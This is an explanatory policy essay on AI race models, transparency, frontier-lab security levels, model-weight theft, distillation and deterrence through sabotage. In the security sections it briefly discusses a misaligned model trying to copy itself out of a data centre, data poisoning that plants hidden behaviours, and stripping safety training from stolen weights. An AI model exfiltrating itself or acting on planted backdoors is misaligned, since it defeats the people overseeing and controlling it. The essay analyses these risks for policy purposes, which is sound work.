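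People disagree about where AI stands on this scale. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed to experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, and many forecasts now put it much sooner. But a race can be near its end without being decisive, if luck or fast imitation still determines who leads.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players' willingness to develop unsafely depended on their position in the race and their rivals' earlier actions. These results come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game. The paper recommends more transparency and monitoring, so that players feel less pressure to match unsafe rivals. But transparency also shows developers when they are behind. If real developers respond to being behind by taking more risks, learning about a wide gap will reduce risk-taking less than Emery-Xu and colleagues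 expect.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

In the models so far, each side chooses its safety level once, so it can use information only to decide how far to cut corners. Real companies can also choose to go slowly for as long as their rivals do, but to do that they need to see what their rivals are doing.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change how fast they advance their AI capabilities at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The firms can avoid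 the risk by "pacing", where both advance at speed *g* and stay level with safety.

If the risk of disaster is low, pacing can't last, because either firm does better by racing. If the risk is high enough, pacing is stable. In between, both pacing and racing are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm keeps a new model hidden for a time *L* before releasing it. A firm that cheats can race for that long before its rival notices, building a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). Pacing fails if the risk is low and survives if it is high, whatever the value of *L*. If the risk is intermediate, pacing survives only if *L* is short enough.

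An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a year of racing multiplies a firm's own profit by 1.65 and its rival's by 0.67 (in the model's terms, rates of 0.5 and −0.4 a year). Safety improves at half of full speed, firms discount the future at 20 percent a year, and the risk of disaster is 10 percent a year whenever capability is ahead of safety. Pacing forever is then worth 1 ÷ (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1), or 6.67 years of current profit. Cheating is worth 5 + *L* years, where *L* is the number of years a new model stays hidden. So the firms can keep to a slow pace if new models stay hidden for no more than 1.67 years, or 20 months. That limit falls to about eight months if the risk of disaster is 7 percent a year, and below 5 percent even instant detection is not enough to keep the firms to a slow pace.

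Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as the nonprofit METR work inside the company. This supports building evaluation infrastructure and is a reason to be wary of secrecy. A company can still guard its model weights closely while reporting how capable its unreleased models are. But transparency doesn't guarantee a joint slowdown, even though it makes one possible. Whatever the lag in observing a rival's progress, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race because each expects the other to.

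Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), gives a reason to worry about partial transparency. It assumes that stopping is permanent and that a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium even though both firms would rather stop together. If detection is fast, they do stop, only slightly later than they would with perfect information.

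The result changes when each firm suspects its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection then makes it less risky to keep racing until the rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops. In one numerical case, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 percent, and time is measured in units over which continued racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster. The firms can agree to stop together if news of whether the rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive on average. Between 2.3 and 0.56 units, that agreement breaks down. Below 0.56 units, the news arrives fast enough that a rational firm will risk stopping first. Within a certain range of mistrust, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where a large one would help.

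### Publishing the discoveries themselves

Knowing how far a rival has progressed is different from knowing how it got there. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies progressing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every domain. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys all three.

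In Gan's baseline, the racing companies take 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the best pace for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 percent. The results also depend on how decisive an early arrival is. If it counts for half as much as in the baseline, the race takes 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. If it counts for twice as much, the race takes about 15 months and the chance is 81 percent.

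Gan shows that if every company published its findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule. Nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would advance everyone's AI, so each would take the whole added risk into account. Theft of model weights also makes a lead worth less, but only the thief gains. Gan notes that real publication falls short because releases come late, companies hold some research back, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also omits criminals and terrorists, who could read the findings too.

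Audits are a different kind of transparency, because they don't give rivals anything they can use. Gan considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies promised internal controls and outside auditors but no limit on speed. If audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the companies would respond by racing harder. The extra racing would offset only part of the audits' benefit, so they would still be well worth having.

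None of these figures is an estimate. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the value of arriving early so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to capability research. No such value exists if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent.

### What the models leave out

The models' conclusions depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, questions whether AI is an arms race at all, since going fast may be a bad idea even for a selfish developer. If so, developers could still race for a prize that doesn't exist, and the most useful information would be about the technology's dangers rather than about rivals. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected instead that companies earn money and influence from each slightly better model,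 so the pressure to hurry doesn't depend on one final prize.

Most of the models also assume two or three identical players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this among its limitations, along with the assumption that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate regardless of how much the players invest in it. Real rivals differ in skill, caution and access to chips, and a disclosure that calms one may alarm another. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

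These models also simplify information unrealistically. A rival's capability is either known or unknown, or becomes known after a delay, and nobody bluffs, spies or publishes only flattering results. The range of harms is narrow too. A would-be dictator who builds a safe AI counts as a success, so the models can't be used to assess whether openness would increase or reduce power concentration.

The largest gap in these models is that nobody outside the race acts on the disclosed information. Supporters of testing and incident reporting mainly want officials, customers and the public to have this information so that they can demand precautions or impose a rule on every company. In Gan's model, if only one company adopts the coordinated pace, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three companies would bring. A disclosure that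 makes rivals slightly more reckless could therefore still lower risk overall if it leads a government to impose such a rule, but none of these models includes an estimate of how likely that is.

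## What stronger security at AI companies protects

A thief who copies a model's weights gets an expensively trained model for almost nothing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than a cent per thousand words. Thiergart (2025) notes in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that a thief can also strip out the safety training. The company can no longer see who is using the stolen copy or cut them off.

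Algorithmic insights are the methods and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. A thief who stole them would still need chips and data to build a model, but could save years of work. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the computing power that language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer two years behind who stole all the missing methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

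Training data is usually less valuable to steal, since companies scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from suppliers who also sell to others. The greater danger is that someone alters the data to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to access model weights. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a device. Others include bribing or blackmailing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery, reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions and breaking in with weapons. The researchers used interviews with 32 experts to score how feasible each method is for five classes of attacker. Eight are probably beyond all attackers except capable states. Each security level describes what it would take to stop one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below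 it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Very few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
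| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | No network connection to the outside, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

A company cannot make up for a security gap in one place by spending more in another. Guards and encryption at the data centre achieve little if a researcher keeps a copy of the weights on a laptop.

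The levels rest on expert judgement, because states' most advanced attacks rarely become public. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everybody out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

### Protecting ideas

Few people need direct access to the weights, but researchers have to discuss methods to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define a separate scale of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker. They identify 44 ways insights can leak. The experts they consulted rated human routes, such as spies and careless conversations at conferences, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

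The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know all of it. ISL1 and ISL2 are close to ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of documents and a programme to detect disloyal insiders. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company might have to move researchers into shielded facilities and restrict their travel and communication, perhaps with government help. A company can reasonably aim for, say, SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, though some of the insights would then probably leak to any state that tried hard enough.

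### Building the top level in advance

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft contains 43 controls in 10 families, written as additions to the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, so that by 2028 or 2029 a company could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

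The weights would stay in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Hardware would cap how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, so at an illustrative cap of 100 kilobytes a second, copying it out would take about 230 days, even if nobody noticed. The same cap would allow about 17,000 words of text out each second. That is plenty for human researchers, but it could be tight for thousands of AI agents doing research and would be far too little for a popular chatbot. The draft suggests discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before its output leaves the enclave, which would reduce the amount of text sent out.

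Companies cannot add these protections quickly, because chip makers have to design security features into a chip before manufacturing it, builders have to shield the rooms, and the company needs enough vetted staff for two authorised people to be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues leave some large questions open, including whether private background checks are good enough and whether companies could still train one model across several sites.

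Preparing for SL5 is a lower-regret option than imposing it now. IFP argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress, because companies can wait to use them until a model is dangerous enough to justify the disruption. The option is still expensive, since IFP expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars.

The SL5 standard may also come too late. It is meant mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research, and the draft notes that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the task force behind the standard, warns in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. According to MATS, a research training programme, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier companies.

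### Where the companies stand

All public ratings of AI companies on RAND's scale are estimates. In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much further behind. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a December 2026 *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

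Anthropic objected that RAND had made these assessments without access to its internal systems. This is reasonable, because outsiders cannot easily see who has access to the weights or how well the interfaces prevent copying. But in its August risk report, Anthropic treated sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer's security was good enough. The exact level of security is uncertain, but there is little dispute that a determined state could probably get in.

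Insights look even more exposed. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026 and reached the company's internal code. This does not show that Hacktron could have taken the weights, which a company can guard separately.

IFP argues that companies spend too little on security because each bears only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily may fall behind competitors that don't. If this is right, public money or a requirement that applies to all companies would add protection that the market would not supply.

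### Is defence against states hopeless?

Some people conclude that companies should not bother trying to keep states out. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, calls them "security doomers" in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* but concedes much of their case. Attackers need to succeed only once. Companies are at most a few months ahead of their closest competitors, so they cannot accept measures that halve the speed of research. Requiring security clearances for everyone would be impractical because many essential staff are not US citizens.

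Brundage proposes protecting the weights of the most capable models very well and letting many algorithmic secrets leak. Weights are suited to this because the files are huge and almost nobody needs to handle them directly, so a company can strictly limit what leaves the data centre and still let people use the model. Brundage points out that the organisations that vouch for websites' identities routinely protect cryptographic keys that are worth billions of dollars and that billions of people rely on. The aim is to make stealing a model cost more than building one. Governments and companies could share the cost of developing the tools.

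The comparison with keys is imperfect because a key fits inside one small sealed device, while a large model has to run on many chips at once. Brundage acknowledges that the hardware protections this requires were not ready for models of that size.

A harder problem is that a rival with the leaked insights could train its own model. Brundage replies that insights are useful only to someone with enough chips, and that governments can control chips more easily than ideas. Securing weights is therefore most useful against rivals who are short of chips, while it mainly forces a state with plenty of them to spend time and money on training.

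### Which benefits depend on who is ahead

Most benefits of security do not depend on which company or country leads. Whoever built a dangerous model, it is good to keep criminals from getting an unrestricted copy and to prevent tampering, such as a foreign agency planting a backdoor to use in wartime. Thiergart argues that sabotage would be a growing threat even if China caught up, because two evenly matched rivals would each gain a lot by disrupting the other when AI starts to speed up AI research.

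Strong security can also help contain a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the data centre. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of disloyal insider and expect many defences against insiders to work against it too, though the first draft has no measures designed specifically for that threat. Thiergart doubts that any system could hold a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but thinks containment could gain time.

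Stronger security could also preserve US companies' lead. Harjas argues that a theft by China would leave them with no lead to use for safety. Preserving the lead helps safety only if the leader is more cautious than the thief and actually slows down when it matters. Someone who expects the leader to use its whole advantage to go faster should give this benefit no weight, and someone who fears what the leader would do with lasting dominance may count preserving the lead as a harm.

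The case for calling security robustly positive is strongest at SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and ordinary insiders and provides much of the least controversial benefit at a moderate cost. Protecting a lead from a rival state takes SL4 or SL5, where costs are highest and experts disagree most. However, some of the less controversial benefits, such as stopping state sabotage and containing AI, also require SL4 or SL5. IFP expects AI tools to make weaker attackers more dangerous, so SL3 may not keep criminals out for long.

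### Distillation and open-weight models

People can also copy a frontier model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. RAND includes this among its 38 attack methods, but securing the weights doesn't stop it, because the attacker uses the product much as a customer would.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). A month later, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) described a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move records of a model's reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

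Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation. He has not seen proof that the Chinese company DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, and even if it did, R1 still performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, limit the value of security more directly. The best of them are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. Suppose criminals would steal a new model two months after a company finishes it, and an open-weight model matches it after eight months. Preventing the theft keeps the new model's capabilities from them for six months. This is worth a lot if people use the time to fix vulnerable software or prepare other defences, and much less if they don't. Open-weight models may lag further behind on a particular dangerous skill than on general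 tests, or less far.

Stronger security makes more difference for models that a company keeps to itself. Outsiders cannot distil these models because they cannot query them, and a company that is automating its own research may have internal models well ahead of anything on sale. The SL5 draft is mainly meant to protect these internal models.

How long security can preserve a national lead depends partly on how rivals catch up. If Chinese developers rely mainly on distillation, detecting and blocking bulk collection of a model's answers may protect a US lead more than stronger defenses against theft would. If their own research matters more, they can keep closing the gap even without theft or distillation.

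## How stronger security could raise risk

Theft of an AI model hurts the company that built it, but some critics think the threat of theft has useful side effects. It makes an AI race less worth winning, lets rivals see each other's progress, and stops one owner from keeping a powerful model to itself. Better security would weaken all three effects. A separate objection is that security measures slow down the researchers who work under them.

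### A bigger prize for winning

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build human-level AI could dominate everyone else, so each would have a strong reason to invest and hurry. Any improvement in security should therefore make racing more attractive, and developers in a hurry take fewer precautions.

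In a hypothetical example, two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If the loser steals the winner's model, the loser gets part of the prize.

| Share of the prize a theft transfers | Chance of theft | Winner expects | Loser expects | Gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 80% | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Half | 20% | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| A tenth | 80% | 92 | 8 | 84 |
| A tenth | 20% | 98 | 2 | 96 |

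If a theft transfers half the prize, cutting the chance of theft from 80 to 20 percent quadruples the gain from winning rather than losing. The value of a shortcut that adds ten percentage points to a developer's chance of winning then rises from 2 to 8 percent of the prize. If a theft transfers only a tenth of the prize, the same cut raises the gain from winning by about a seventh. The argument therefore depends on theft transferring a large part of the prize.

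Some security researchers assume that stealing a model destroys its developer's competitive advantage. *CloakLM* (2026), which presents a way of hiding model weights in a chip's memory, says theft eliminates this advantage "entirely". But investors don't behave as if this were true. *Hot Take* itself raises the puzzle that OpenAI secured $40 billion in one funding round, with the explicit goal of building human-level AI, at a time when states could almost certainly steal its models. Companies also spend heavily on open-weight models, which people can copy without stealing anything.

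Perhaps investors think theft is unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Or investors may expect to profit even if a model is stolen, since a thief needs a lot of chips to serve many customers, most businesses would not buy from a thief, and a stolen model is soon out of date. They may also not have thought about theft. If any of these explanations is right, stronger security would do little to make companies race harder than they already do.

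This is weaker evidence about states, which may care less about revenue than about whether a rival has the same weapons. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that nations have no good reason to race, partly because of the risk of theft. In their starting game, two states get 3 each if neither races, and a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gets 2, which they lower to 1 to reflect the dangers. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does. But they also lower the 4 to 3, because a state that builds human-level AI first may still fail to dominate its rivals, who could steal the model or sabotage the project. With that change, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival doesn't race.

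Only the order of these numbers is supposed to matter, but stronger security could change that order. If states could no longer steal models, racing alone might again be worth more than mutual restraint. The threat of sabotage would remain, as would the possibility that no country can get far enough ahead to dominate.

The best reply is that theft can also make a race worse, because it brings the rivals closer together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and a theft shrinks the lead from 0.2 to 0.05, safety falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If security prevents the theft but makes losing so much worse that enmity doubles to 1, safety is 0.2, still twice the level after the theft. In this model, security helps as long as it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity. It does harm if the rivals would be close together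 even without theft, because there is then little lead to protect.

An intense race also has limited room to get worse, because developers have already dropped most of their precautions. The racing argument is therefore most worrying where states are nearly level and not yet racing hard, but would start if they could keep others from stealing what they built.

### Progress that nobody outside can see

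Nick Marsh writes in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project blog, that "bad security is kind of like transparency." He expects data centres built to SL5, the security level meant to withstand the most capable states, to reduce theft massively, but they might also make a secret intelligence explosion more likely. In such an explosion, AI systems would rapidly build better AI systems without outsiders knowing.

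With stronger security, fewer people know what the best models can do, and less of that information gets out through leaks and spies. The company, perhaps together with its government, can then hand its research over to AI without anyone else noticing. By the time legislators or rival states find out, it may be too late for them to demand safeguards or negotiate. Marsh lists SL5 data centres among five policies that could turn out good or bad, and most of the AI Futures Project's staff tentatively agree with the post.

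Marsh's priorities explain much of the worry. The post ranks an agreement between the United States and China to slow down far above a plan in which the United States builds a lead of a year or more and uses it for safety research. Security helps the plan to build a lead by protecting that lead, but the agreement requires each country to be confident that the other is not training forbidden models. Fudenberg and Koh show that hidden progress makes cheating on a joint slowdown more attractive, which supports Marsh's view.

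Still, the transparency that weak security creates does more to inform foreign governments than to support oversight at home. A Chinese spy who breaks into an American company reports to Beijing, so Congress and the American public learn nothing. But voluntary disclosure cannot fully replace spying, because a spy can get information that the company did not select. A company that openly shows a rival its best model could be holding back a better one, or could have weakened the one on display, and the rival would struggle to tell.

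Securing a model's weights does not necessarily hide what the model can do. A cap on how fast data leaves the building does not stop an outside evaluator from testing the model or an employee from describing it to an official. Dividing staff into compartments and restricting who they can talk to would hide much more. Marsh's argument therefore applies more strongly to protecting research ideas than to protecting weights, although SL5 would also reduce the number of people who work near the model.

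*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing itself is likely to promote secrecy and make robust public debate harder. If better security did intensify a race, the racing and the secrecy would reinforce each other.

*A small observation about the AI arms race* suggests that companies that keep their discoveries from each other may each end up knowing different things. If they decide to cooperate when human-level AI looks close, perhaps to make it safer, combining their knowledge could produce a sudden jump in capabilities. This would require the companies to keep quite different secrets for a long time, which seems doubtful while researchers move between them and, as Brundage notes, take secrets along.

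### Deterrence that depends on weak defences

Some strategists want AI projects to remain vulnerable to attack by rival states. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival trying to gain dominance through AI disables the rival's project. States that expect this response have less reason to seek dominance. The disabling state would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if necessary, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

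In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue for a form of deterrence that keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other". They warn that an opaque and heavily hardened race would invite panic, and advise states not to harden their projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation.

Good security would leave states unsure of each other's progress and remove their milder options for stopping a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced model there. Anyone who relies on mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) therefore has to count some protection against sabotage, usually seen as a benefit of security, as a harm.

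Many critics doubt that MAIM would work even if security stayed poor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives examples of both false alarms and missed advances. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might watch chips and data centres closely but miss a better algorithm, much as the DeepSeek R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Spies sent to measure a rival's progress can also bring back secrets that speed up their own side's work.

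*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, adds that red lines are unclear and attacks are hard to attribute. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption of the scheme, that states can monitor progress and interrupt it before it goes too far.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. They also say most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to respond. They see poor visibility as a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

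Stronger security would do little harm here if MAIM would fail anyway, but could do serious harm if MAIM would work. However, Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope that inspections and checks on the location of chips will eventually supplement spying. Such checks could keep projects visible while their weights stay secure. Keeping projects vulnerable to sabotage is harder to reconcile with SL5. Limits on outgoing data protect more against theft than against sabotage, because training needs a lot of incoming data, but SL5 includes many other defences against intruders.

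### Who has the only copy

Stronger security lets a company or state keep sole use of its best model for longer. If that is long enough to gain control of an economy or win a war, a temporary lead can become lasting dominance. A state might use the model against other states, or a few executives or officials might use it against their own country. This counts against security only if the threat of theft would otherwise have helped stop them.

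Model theft might be an obstacle to keeping a lead in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a rival that can steal a model may always catch up, provided it also has the skill to use and improve the model. But theft is not the only obstacle, since rivals can also distil models, sabotage projects or make the same discoveries themselves.

In 2026, before the wider release of Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences. *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* calls this a useful precedent, but objects that it let a small number of private actors decide who could prepare for a threat of potentially national importance. Anthropic could make that choice only while nobody else had the weights.

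In a joint statement described in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other technology companies made the related argument that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Some of the signatories publish open-weight models or sell the chips to run them, so they had a commercial interest in making this argument. It supports sharing models deliberately more than it supports leaving them easy to steal.

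Stealing model weights spreads power to whoever has the best spies. According to *Lock Down the Labs*, in *Situational Awareness*, an American company that cannot secure its weights is "just building AGI for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), and perhaps for North Korea too. A second powerful owner might restrain the first abroad, but it would not protect people whose own government used the model against them.

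Security can also protect against misuse of a model by the company that owns it. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends information security that is robust even against senior executives, so that nobody can secretly make a model loyal to themselves or run a copy without its safeguards. It also recommends sharing information about what models can do and how companies use their computing power, and giving several independent parties access to the capabilities. Requiring several people, including some from outside the company, to approve access to a model limits the power a chief executive would gain from controlling that access alone.

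Governments have another reason to want strong security. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that restraining a catastrophically dangerous model that has already been built would require monitoring how the developer runs it and ensuring that no copies leave. The developer could remove the weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider, and nobody yet knows how to verify that a company has deleted a model. A government that worries about power concentration may therefore need stronger security than a company would choose, including security against the company itself.

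### Slower research

Safety researchers need the strongest models too. They test how a model behaves, retrain copies of it and look for ways around its safeguards, and much of this work requires broad access to the model. Under strict security rules, they may have to wait for approval before each experiment, discuss results with fewer colleagues and keep their data on site.

Research on models' inner workings would be especially hard. If one layer of a large model produces 16,000 numbers for each word it processes, at two bytes per number, a record of that layer takes 32 kilobytes per word. Under the SL5 draft's illustrative cap of 100 kilobytes a second, the records for about three words could leave the building each second, compared with about 17,000 words of ordinary text. Researchers could do the analysis inside the building instead, but they would then need vetting and supervision.

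The same rules also slow capability research, so the friction raises risk only if it slows safety research more, or slows careful developers more than careless ones. If everyone slowed down equally, the effect would probably be good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that legislation, international agreements and public deliberation take time and that nobody can speed them up at will, so slower AI progress would give these processes longer to work.

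Stronger security could plausibly hinder safety research more than capability research, because safety researchers often need to know how the strongest model behaves, while capability researchers can try many ideas on small models. But a company could give its safety team priority for secure workspace and access, though its products would suffer somewhat.

The danger that security slows careful developers is easier to quantify. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a careless rival, and security slows its research by 20 percent. Its lead shrinks by a fifth of a month every month and is gone after 15 months. With the 50 percent slowdown that Brundage uses as a hypothetical, the lead lasts six months. Brundage adds that researchers might get so annoyed that they leave for a competitor, though he says most security measures have a much smaller effect.

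With a 5 percent slowdown, the company loses only three quarters of a month over the same 15 months. If a theft by the rival would erase the whole three-month lead, the rules protect the lead on balance when they prevent a theft that had more than a 25 percent chance of happening. So measures that slow the company only slightly can help it keep its lead even in a race, while drastic ones probably need a rule that binds competitors too.

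There are ways to make security less burdensome. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to fund well-documented software that lets staff query and adapt a model without being able to copy it. He also cites single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services and is both safer and more convenient than what it replaced. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes background checks for researchers in sensitive roles that would borrow parts of the government's clearance process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a formal clearance. None of these measures helps if the less careful competitor is abroad and ignores the rules.

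### When security still comes out ahead

The racing, secrecy and deterrence arguments are mostly about what states can steal, see or sabotage. They are weak arguments against SL3, because the most capable states could still break in. *Hot Take* sets misuse aside and accepts that the case for more security is much stronger for someone who worries mainly about misuse.

At SL4 and SL5, the effect of security on risk depends a lot on whether companies tell governments what they are hiding from everyone else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes giving officials sensitive commercial information as low-risk, provided the government can assure companies that the information will be well protected. If it is poorly protected, a spy could learn from the government's files which models are worth stealing. Marsh proposes a joint committee of Congress with the power to demand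 confidential information from AI companies. Because its members would have different loyalties, the committee would also make it harder for a president and a company to keep a breakthrough to themselves.

Telling Congress would not reassure China, so Marsh suggests a first agreement on mutual transparency about AI progress, with checks on each other's large data centres. Marsh also thinks American intelligence could locate a high proportion of the world's AI chips without anyone's cooperation, because data centres are large and run hot. SL5 would not prevent that, though it is hard to tell from a count of chips what a company is doing with them.

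The disagreement is mainly about what will happen to a lead in AI. *Situational Awareness* argues for locking down companies as soon as possible because it predicts that an authoritarian rival will catch up by theft. Brundage would secure the best models' weights but not every research idea. Forethought wants strong security combined with shared access because it fears what a small group could do with a model that only they control. Marsh hopes for a deal with China and is unsure whether SL5 would help or hurt. Hendrycks and Khoja would rather rivals be able to stop each other than have either build an impregnable project. A government that built SL5 data centres and opened them to inspection would meet many of Marsh's concerns. It would still have to persuade Hendrycks and Khoja that a rival who can no longer sabotage the project will not attack it with missiles instead.

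## Technical capacity in government

Telling officials about a secret model reduces risk only if someone in government can understand the information. This requires technical capacity, which has five main parts.

- Staff. People who have trained or tested large models can tell a minister whether a company's claims are plausible and which questions it has avoided.
- Computing power. Testers need chips to run a model thousands of times, or to retrain a copy and see what it can do without its safeguards. If they have none, they can run only the tests the company allows.
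- Access to unreleased models. An agency that sees a model a month early can help hospitals and banks fix the software flaws it is able to find.
- Classified knowledge. Whether a model's advice would really help someone build a weapon depends partly on facts that only governments hold.
- Legal powers to demand information. A company can refuse a voluntary request, and it has the most reason to refuse when the answer is embarrassing.

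Each part of technical capacity is of little use without the others. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which examines OpenAI's proposals for a federal AI law, Khan (2026) writes that the US government has intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers but lacks access to models, up-to-date testing methods and the developers' talent. Even its classified information is hard to use, because the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to get it to testers do not exist in usable form.

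The findings of good tests also have to reach an official who can act on them, and change what that official decides. The disputes below are mostly about these two steps.

### Three agencies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded specialist testing body. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It tests frontier models, often before release, and does its own safety research. It has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release, so it relies on companies' cooperation. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about an eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

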